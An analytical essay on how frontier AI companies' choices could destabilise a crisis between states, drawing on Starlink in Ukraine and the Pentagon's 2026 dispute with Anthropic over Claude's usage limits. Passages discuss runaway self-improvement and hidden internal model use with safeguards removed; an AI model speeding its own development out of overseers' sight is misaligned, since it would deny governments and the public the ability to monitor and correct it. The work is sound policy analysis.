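# Private AI Companies in a Crisis Between States

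## Why a company's decision can matter in a crisis between states

Private companies build the world's most capable AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Chinese contenders include Zhipu and Tencent. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day is called a frontier developer. Governments fund little of this work. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts US federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The leading companies also understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them, and Segal warns that a government could be unprepared for a breakthrough.

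Governments would handle a crisis between states over AI through diplomacy, threats and, at worst, force, but AI companies would keep making decisions while it lasted. One of those decisions might push a government into a move it had not planned, or disrupt one already under way. The government might respond by taking over the company, forcing it to work for the state or ordering it to stop. A rival government would see what the company did but not who was behind it.

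### A rival on the verge

One state might come to believe that a frontier developer in a rival state is close to runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that each generation builds the next one faster. This is also called "recursive self-improvement" or an "intelligence explosion". Either the United States or China could come to believe this about a developer in the other country. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw its Mythos model edging closer to recursive self-improvement and that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had meanwhile warned that AI could threaten human survival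 in an intelligence explosion.

A government that fears a rival's AI progress has a reason to act soon, whether the rival is friendly or hostile. If that progress compounds, a small lead grows into a large one, and sabotage that would stop the work this month might be useless next year. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the feared outcome as a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state get its way in every field indefinitely. They doubt that AI would confer one, because the leading state would still have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a tolerable level. But a government that expects to lose its sovereignty, even mistakenly, may decide that stopping its rival is worth risking nuclear war.

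The developer's home government comes under pressure too. Because it can guess what its rival is thinking, it may want to guard and disperse its data centers, speed up the work until it is too late for sabotage to help, or strike the rival's means of attack first. Any of these steps looks to the rival like proof that its suspicion was right.

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking or escalating first. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) traces it to Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling observed that the fear of being struck first can create pressure to strike first. Under Acton's narrow definition, a crisis is stable if neither government has a reason, real or imagined, to launch a nuclear strike just because it expects one from the other. A mistaken perception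 is therefore enough to make a crisis unstable. Steps well short of an attack can also make it unstable. Putting nuclear forces on alert, for example, can make the weapons harder to destroy but can also alarm the opponent. In October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defense minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet strike.

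In the AI case, the worried state fears a shift in power that it could not reverse later, rather than an imminent attack. That fear is a motive for preventive war, and Schelling's dynamic begins once the other government starts to expect a strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have fought preventive wars over such shifts before, but gives reasons to doubt that this would happen again. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's AI program, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power. According to the paper, the danger would be greatest if it were evident that the other side's leading systems were in an intelligence explosion.

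In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in February 2026 for the research organization RAND, Mazarr expects progress to come in many uneven steps, with no obvious threshold at which a state could decide to attack. Mazarr saw neither Washington nor Beijing thinking in terms of a sudden, decisive leap. The *Qiushi* warning has since weakened that observation a little, though the article did not call for slowing down and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than Beijing's. Gradual progress is reassuring because no single step gives anyone global dominance. But it also means that a nervous government has to judge its rival's position from limited evidence, and a company's public conduct is one of the few things it can see.

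### Continue, release, leak or halt

A developer caught up in such a crisis can keep training, release a model, leak what it has or knows, or halt.

A company can continue training an AI model without announcing it, and will do so unless someone intervenes. Once the rival state has demanded that the work stop, each further week of training brings the home government closer to having to either stop the company or support it. If the government says nothing, it will appear to support the company. Continued training also undercuts promises of restraint. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI; jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail. If such guardrails ever included a limit on training, a single developer exceeding that limit would break the promise, whether or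 not the White House knew.

Patell and Guest give a simple condition for how much a fearful state can doubt such a promise and still hold back from a preventive conflict. Let *c* be the state's loss from that conflict, *V* its loss if the rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it, and *p* the chance that a rival who means well today will have turned aggressive by then. Waiting carries an expected loss of *p* × *V*, so the state holds back only as long as *p* is no larger than *c*/*V*. If defeat would be ten times as bad as the conflict, any chance above one in ten favors fighting. Patell and Guest have in mind changes of leadership and of leaders' aims. A company that the rival government cannot control gives the fearful state another reason to think *p* is high, and no statement by a head of state removes that reason.

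Once a company publishes its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and no later order can recall the copies. A government that wanted to keep one of the model's abilities in reserve must immediately defend against it at home and abroad. Publishing weights can also undermine a government's threats. Washington might warn a rival that it will lose access to American AI unless it accepts some limit, but the rival would have little reason to comply if an American company then published the model Washington meant to withhold.

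A single employee may choose to leak a company's documents or model weights. For example, a newspaper might print a leaked internal test result in the middle of a crisis, showing that a model now does most of the work of training its successor. The government would have hours to confirm, deny or explain the result, with both its own legislature and the rival state listening. If its diplomats had been assuring the rival that none of their country's companies was near that point, they would look like liars, even though they may have believed what they said.

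If a company halts development because it finds its own model dangerous, a frightened rival state would welcome the decision, but it can create problems for the home government. Officials must decide whether to accept the loss of a lead, press other developers to stop as well, or make the company resume. The halt can also undermine negotiations. If the government has been threatening to continue development unless the rival opens its data centers to inspection, the company has made the concession without getting anything in return. Developers have already become involved in arms control, a subject that states usually reserve for themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) describes Anthropic urging its competitors toward a regime of AI arms control.

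A halt has one more weakness. Outsiders cannot easily tell a company that has stopped from a company that has merely stopped publishing.

### What happens inside the company

Internal use means that a company runs a model for its own work, including AI research, before or without releasing it. Runaway self-improvement would consist largely of internal use, so a rival can least observe the development it most fears. When a company sells access to a model, users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and outsiders learn of it mainly when the company chooses to tell them. It also leaves no clear sequence of versions, because engineers can continuously retrain a model and connect it to other systems without a launch date that foreign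 analysts could track.

The models companies use internally may also differ from the ones they release. Companies often remove the safeguards for their own researchers, and they can let a model change experimental code or launch training runs, powers that no customer gets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found mounting evidence that companies already used systems internally, sometimes long before release, and might have strong reasons never to release the most advanced ones.

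A developer's own government sees only slightly more than a foreign one. Kwon and Casper examined the rules as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it, but neither provides for independent verification. Companies have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York, and a crisis could end before either deadline. Under a bill then before the US Congress, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system externally. By contrast, inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site and read the monitoring data as it comes in. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and which safeguards and rules apply.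 These reports would help the home government, but they would not help a rival government if they stayed confidential.

Even AI developers have trouble measuring their own progress. METR (2026), which tests advanced AI systems, gives two self-reported estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity: about fourfold, from Anthropic's documentation of its model Mythos Preview, and about twofold, from METR's own work. Both came with strong warnings against taking the numbers at face value. A foreign intelligence service would have to guess at that progress from electricity use, chip purchases and gossip.

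### Nationalize, commandeer, order to stop

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments will intervene in frontier AI companies before long, as AI gains military and economic importance. They favor an internationally coordinated halt and consider today's light regulation unsafe, but their prediction does not depend on those views. A state that wants to intervene has three blunt tools.

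Nationalization means the state takes ownership or full operating control of the company. Officials then decide what the next training run is for and have to keep several hundred sought-after researchers from leaving.

When a state commandeers a company, the company stays privately owned, but the state compels it to serve public purposes. The best-known American tool for this is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put national-defense orders ahead of other business. The company keeps its other customers, but it must use some of its computing power, or its best model, for the government's priorities.

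An order to stop is a binding instruction to halt the training, internal use or release of a model, like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. It gives the state no new ability and leaves the weights and staff where they are. It can take effect quickly because the company only has to stop what it is doing. Anyone with an account can check that a company has withdrawn a product, but checking that its engineers have stopped using a model internally requires access to the company's own machines.

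These measures also change what a rival can reasonably conclude. After nationalization, whatever the project does is an act of the state. If the government commandeers the company, a rival could still dispute whether the company's remaining private work counts as an act of the state. A government that has shown it can halt a company within days by ordering it to stop will find it harder to claim next time that it had no control.

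### How a rival reads a company

Attribution is the judgment that a particular state did, ordered or accepted an act. International law has tests for it, but a government in a crisis will judge faster and on less evidence. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), gives a reason to expect governments to err toward attributing acts to a state. Its ninth hypothesis proposes that actors see the behavior of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is".

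Jervis's reasoning is mostly about familiarity. Officials see the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions inside their own government, but they see only the other government's final policies. They find it easier to construct a rational plan that would explain those policies than to imagine the muddle that produced them, even though they know that no such plan would explain their own. They are also reluctant to admit that some events do not fit their theory, so they treat accidents as part of the plan. Jervis gives the example of labor disputes, in which each side may wrongly believe that the other takes its orders from the international union's office or from company headquarters.

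Jervis discusses, under another hypothesis, a diplomatic case that is closer to the position of an AI company. In the late 1880s the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both governments grew more suspicious.

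Jervis offered hypotheses with illustrations and did not measure how often the error occurs. The closest thing to a measurement for AI is Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, which studies how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Google DeepMind released in 2016. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and combined comparison series to estimate how many would have dealt with AI had AlphaGo never appeared. The actual number rose well above that estimate. Military authors also treated the company's abilities as a signal of American AI power, although DeepMind was a London firm with an American owner. The study documents only that they took a company's skill as a measure of a country's strength, which is a smaller step than believing that the country ordered what the company did.

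Sometimes officials are right to see a government's plan behind a foreign company's act. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology firms, but concedes that their interests and the state's do not always overlap. American officials who share that view may be right about a particular act by a Chinese company, or they may be making the mistake Jervis described, and it is hard to tell which from Washington. Beijing has the same difficulty with American companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Jervis's eighth hypothesis, that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, makes the problem worse, because officials who imagine a plan behind a company's act are then likely to imagine an unfriendly one.

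Comparing real cases requires knowing four things: what the company decided, what its government knew beforehand, how quickly the government could compel the company, and how rivals interpreted the decision. Prior knowledge matters because a government that learned of the decision from the news can truthfully say it did not know in advance, though it may not be believed. Speed matters because a power that takes months to use is of little help in a confrontation that lasts a week. Rivals seldom publish their reasoning, so it usually has to be inferred from what they did next.

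## Starlink in Ukraine: a company decides during a war

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns Starlink, a network of thousands of low-flying satellites that connects small ground terminals to the internet. In 2022 Musk had to decide how far his company should support one side in a war against a nuclear-armed state. Starlink is not an AI system, but a frontier AI developer could face the same choice.

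Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and a cyberattack disabled the Viasat satellite system that the Ukrainian military relied on. Two days later a Ukrainian minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for help, and within hours Musk announced that Starlink was working in Ukraine. SpaceX, Poland, the United States and others sent terminals. By 2023 Ukraine had more than 42,000 in use, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald. Soldiers told the Times that they now needed about a minute to hit a target after finding it, instead of nearly 20. SpaceX knows where each terminal is and can block service by area (geofencing). In *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (Farrow, 2023), three people who helped bring Starlink to Ukraine said they had at first overlooked how much depended on Musk personally.

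### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships with explosive sea drones at Sevastopol, a port in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. A year later Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that on the night of the planned attack Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast. According to Isaacson, the drones lost their connection and washed ashore, and Musk acted because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

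Musk disputed this at once. According to Snopes (2023), he wrote that SpaceX had never activated Starlink in the area and so had nothing to switch off. He said he had instead refused an emergency request from Ukraine to extend coverage to Sevastopol. Isaacson then corrected himself in posts that KTVZ reproduced, writing that Musk now told him the policy was already in place and he had only reaffirmed it that night. The Washington Post, which had published an excerpt from the book, also issued a correction. In the wording KRDO carried, Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack, which differs slightly from Musk's claim that it was never activated.

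Later that month Musk gave another reason. US sanctions covered Crimea, he said in remarks quoted by The Kyiv Independent, so SpaceX could not turn on the service there without the government's approval. He added that he would have obeyed a presidential directive to do so, but that none came. Snopes asked the Treasury Department whether the sanctions had this effect but had received no answer by the time it published.

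In all these accounts, Ukraine asked for coverage and Musk refused, but they don't establish whether the sanctions or Musk's own policy had kept Crimea without service. If it was the sanctions, the US government had set the default and Musk declined to seek an exception. If it was Musk's policy, a private citizen had set a limit on a war based on his own estimate of the nuclear risk. A Russian official who knew only about the sanctions could reasonably have taken the missing coverage for American policy.

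### The reported shutdown around Kherson

A Reuters investigation (2025) described a more drastic decision. In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing on Kherson, a strategic region north of the Black Sea. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage there and in other areas Russia had seized, including part of Donetsk province. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One of the three people dated the order to September 30, and the other two recalled that it came around then.

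Ukrainian surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for Ukraine's failure to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the outage at most delayed the advance there.

SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but did not identify an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing."

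The evidence for the outage is strong. Two years before the Reuters investigation, a Ukrainian signals soldier told Farrow that Starlink had stopped working as his unit crossed into contested territory. The Financial Times had reported outages in five regions. But advancing troops would also have lost their connection if SpaceX had merely left its geofence at the old front line. The New York Times reported something similar, that Musk restricted coverage along the front as it moved and that Ukrainian officials messaged SpaceX to restore service where the army was advancing. Fedorov said the company responded "very promptly".

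Reuters' three sources contradict that milder explanation. They said that coverage had previously extended to Ukraine's prewar border and that Musk ordered its removal. Their accounts agree, but all three sources are anonymous, and they inferred his motive, fear of nuclear retaliation, from concerns he voiced later. The length of the outage is also uncertain, since one Ukrainian specialist remembered it lasting several hours and another several days.

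### What Washington knew and could do

American officials knew that Musk was worried. On September 21, Vladimir Putin called up reservists and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Russia's territorial integrity were at risk. Reuters found that around that time Musk spent weeks talking privately with senior Biden administration officials. A former White House staffer said that US intelligence and security officials expressed concern that Putin might carry out the threat, and that Musk asked whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink. The government may therefore have added to the fear behind the order, although it did not give the order itself. When Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic during the outage, their counterparts could explain very little.

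The Pentagon had no enforceable contract with SpaceX for this service. A senior defense official told Farrow that the Pentagon could not hold Musk "in breach of contract or something". SpaceX had warned the Pentagon that it would not keep funding the service, which it estimated would cost about $400 million a year. On October 7 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, called Musk from a hotel room in Paris. Following his talking points, Kahl thanked Musk, acknowledged the expense and pleaded for a few weeks to work out a contract. Musk agreed after about fifteen minutes.

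During the call, Musk said that he could see "the entire war unfolding" on a map of Starlink activity. He also had his own opinion about where the war should stop. The US government, which was bargaining with him, was one of SpaceX's biggest customers, but it also depended on the company because NASA then had no other way to launch crews from American soil.

Musk later claimed that he would have obeyed a presidential directive. If that is true, a directive would have been quicker than a contract, but nobody tested the claim. When the Crimea story broke in 2023, senators asked why a government official had not made the decision. Senator Jack Reed told Fortune (2023) that "neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on national security.

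### The contract and the switch

The Pentagon confirmed on June 1, 2023, almost eight months after Kahl's call, that it had hired SpaceX to provide communications in Ukraine. It withheld the price and terms, according to Defense News (2023). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a deal with SpaceX that month. Two people familiar with it told the New York Times that it covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. That was roughly one percent of the terminals in the country. For the other terminals, Kahl had hoped that a contract would at least prevent Musk from turning off the service altogether.

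Musk may have welcomed the loss of control. Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon* reports Isaacson's explanation that Musk wanted to distance himself from responsibility for the war. A company that fears the consequences of a decision may be glad to let the state make it. After the Crimea refusal, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told reporters that future contracts should state explicitly that the military could use in war what it bought (Fortune, 2023). The issue returned when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models.

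In October 2026, a dispute over Starshield, the military version of Starlink, showed that a transfer of control may settle little. On the night of October 13 to 14, terminals mounted on moving Ukrainian equipment began to lose their connection. Service partly returned on the evening of October 14, but only for terminals moving at up to about 160 kilometers per hour. The limit hampered strike drones and the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russia's Shahed attack drones.

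Explanations followed in quick succession:

- On the first day, Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) quoted a presidential adviser and a former defense ministry adviser who said that SpaceX had imposed the limit. The former adviser, Serhii Sternenko, also suggested that the company might have acted at the Trump administration's request, according to Katola (2026), in *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions*.
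- Musk replied that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so that any limits were up to the military or the president, as the Ukrainian news site h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026) reports.
- Two US officials and a Western official then said that the order had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official denied that President Trump had ever asked for it.
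- Other Western media then reported that Musk himself had initiated the restrictions, as Meduza's *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026) notes.

These accounts can all be partly true. Musk could have proposed the limit, someone in the White House could have adopted it, and SpaceX could have carried it out. President Zelensky called it a matter of "political will" and appealed to Musk. Ukraine had trouble finding out who had decided even though it could speak directly to both Washington and SpaceX, and a rival government would have had less information.

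### How Moscow read it

Russia addressed its public warnings to Western states. In September 2022, before the reported shutdown, it complained to the United Nations about the military use of commercial satellites and warned that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" could become a legitimate target for retaliation. Konstantin Vorontsov, a senior arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, repeated the warning at the UN on October 26. In the text published by the Russian state agency TASS, he objected to the use of civilian space systems in armed conflicts "by the United States and its allies". According to BusinessWorld, he named no satellite company, but SpaceNews reports that Russia had been attacking Starlink in particular for months.

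Vorontsov called the satellites "quasi-civilian," which acknowledged their private ownership but gave the owners no protection. He also didn't allow for the possibility that a company might act against its government's wishes, even though Musk had by then refused the Crimea request and threatened to stop funding the service. This fits Jervis's ninth hypothesis, that officials see other states as more centralized than they are, but it is weak evidence for it. Moscow had some grounds for blaming Western governments, because they were donating terminals and paying for part of the service. Vorontsov was also making a public threat, and blaming Washington put pressure on it to restrain the company, so he could have said the same thing even if he knew that Musk made his own decisions.

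There are signs that Moscow did know. Kahl told Farrow that when he and Musk spoke by phone, Musk volunteered that he had talked with Putin. Musk later denied discussing Ukraine with Putin. If the conversation took place, the Kremlin was dealing with Musk separately while its diplomats treated his satellites as an instrument of the West. Kahl's impression was that Musk was nervous about how Russia saw Starlink and was looking for a way to placate Moscow.

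The warnings may have influenced the company more than the government. Reuters could not establish whether Russia had ever tried to attack a Starlink facility, though Musk has complained of persistent jamming. Yet in October 2026 Musk cited the danger of a Russian attack as one of the main reasons Starlink had to remain civilian. Using it for clearly offensive strikes, he wrote, would make the satellites "fair game", and debris from destroying them could make space unusable. A rival can put pressure on a company directly, without first persuading the company's government.

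Some Russians have also directed their anger at Musk by name. In February 2026 SpaceX, working with Ukraine, blocked the Starlink terminals Russian forces were using at the front. Vladimir Solovyov, a pro-Kremlin television host, responded by threatening Starlink's factories and satellites, according to a social media post that TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* reproduced. Solovyov does not speak for the Russian government, so his threat shows only that some Russians close to power can distinguish the company from the state when it suits them.

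### Where the comparison with AI holds

Starlink's effects are far easier to see than an AI company's work. SpaceX can cut service in one area and leave it running in the next, and users notice almost immediately. After it blocked the Russian terminals on February 1, 2026, the Institute for the Study of War soon judged that Russia was becoming less able to strike Ukrainian supply lines. A rival that wants to know whether SpaceX is holding Ukraine back can watch where Ukrainian drones fly. Outsiders can hardly verify that a frontier AI developer has halted its work, so a halt would reassure a frightened rival much less than a cut in satellite coverage would.

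Soldiers near Kherson knew that their Starlink terminals had failed, but they could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision in California. The reported order did not become public for almost three years. With internal AI work, a rival would have to guess what the company had done before it could ask who had ordered it.

The two cases also differ in what forces a company to decide. Musk had to answer Ukraine's request for coverage near Crimea that night, and people outside the company knew about the request. A developer that keeps training receives no such request, so its government could miss its chance to intervene.

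Musk's position in the autumn of 2022 applies more easily to AI. He acted on his own estimate of the risk of nuclear war, when officials had no agreement with him to enforce and did not know what he would do next. An AI developer's chief executive could do the same after concluding that a model was too dangerous to continue, or that stopping would let a rival win. The government's first response would probably be a phone call like Kahl's, because a contract takes months to negotiate.

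The terms of such a contract would matter as much as its existence. The Pentagon gained control over a few hundred terminals, while SpaceX kept control of the network. A similar AI contract might let the military decide how it uses its own copies of a model, while leaving the company to decide what to train next and what to run internally. A rival state would fear those decisions most, and the contract would give it one more reason to blame the government for them.

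## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused. Between February 24 and March 3, the government threatened to force the company to comply, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and labeled it a national security risk.

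### Two limits on paper

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, recounted the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations. The military policy had always contained the two limits, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk until the dispute.

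Anthropic could not enforce these limits. Once it hands a finished model to the military or a main contractor, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it off, so it might never find out if the Pentagon broke the terms. SpaceX, by contrast, could itself cut off service to a region.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to allow "all lawful uses". Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which made it harder to grant one supplier an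 exception.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If it still refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

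Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. Some agencies blocked Claude that same day.

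The formal justification came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth issued his formal decision on March 3. Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the label as covering only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But the announcements had already alarmed Anthropic's customers, and more than a hundred businesses contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

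By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. Using the act to commandeer Claude would have meant treating it as essential to national defense, even though the label marked it as a danger. Judge Lin later cited the threat as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

### Who should set the limits

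The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters choose the president who commands the military, and Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do. If a supplier adds its own limits, unelected people gain a say in how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* also argues that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology puts operations at risk even if it never intends sabotage.

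Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack does not have time to wait for a supplier to answer. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

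The government's lawyers later also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future Claude to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so the military has to trust its maker not to hide unwanted behavior in the next version.

Anthropic argues that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person across the whole population. Allowing "all lawful uses" would therefore permit a kind of surveillance that lawmakers never had to consider.

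Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but said that today's models were not reliable enough to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted. He also acknowledged the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier and promised a smooth handover if it did.

The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic never disputed, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defense contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. The fear of sabotage could justify broader restrictions, but the government had little evidence for it. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government backed away from that claim once the company showed that it had no access to deployed models. The government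 also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, it challenged the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a label based on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Lin blocked all three on March 26, and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Pentagon rules required the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided the assessment. The ruling left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another model.

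The second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". On September 25 they upheld the label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk.

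On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

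The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

Anthropic therefore had one win and one loss going into December 2026. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work its contractors did for it, but other agencies could use the model. MeriTalk had described much the same division in April, after the courts' first orders. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's final ruling.

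### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The government never carried out its threat to commandeer Claude, so no court has decided whether it could. The day after the ultimatum, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined the Act's powers one by one.

The most familiar is the priority order, which the government regularly uses, including for software. Under such an order, an AI company would have to serve the military first, but with the same product it sells to everyone else.

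The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract. Another power, allocation, lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. It has barely used the power since, so the limits are largely untested. In an AI crisis, officials might try to use it to reserve a developer's data centers for defense work.

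A separate part of the Act allows the government to demand information. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that has since been rescinded. Officials could use such demands to learn what a company is doing internally before a rival's intelligence service does, but the demands do not give them control of a model.

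Whether the Act can change a company's terms of service depends on what counts as the product. The government could say it wants the same Claude on different conditions, and the allocation power explicitly covers conditions. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude only with the limits, so a version without them is a product it does not offer. The regulations also let a company reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language slightly favors the government.

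Forcing a company to retrain its model would be harder to defend. A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, and by default companies may refuse orders for things they do not supply. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts have recently been skeptical when the government claims sweeping powers under ambiguous laws, and Anthropic could argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. In a comparable dispute in 2016, a judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the FBI relied on a law that gave it a weaker claim than the Defense Production Act would.

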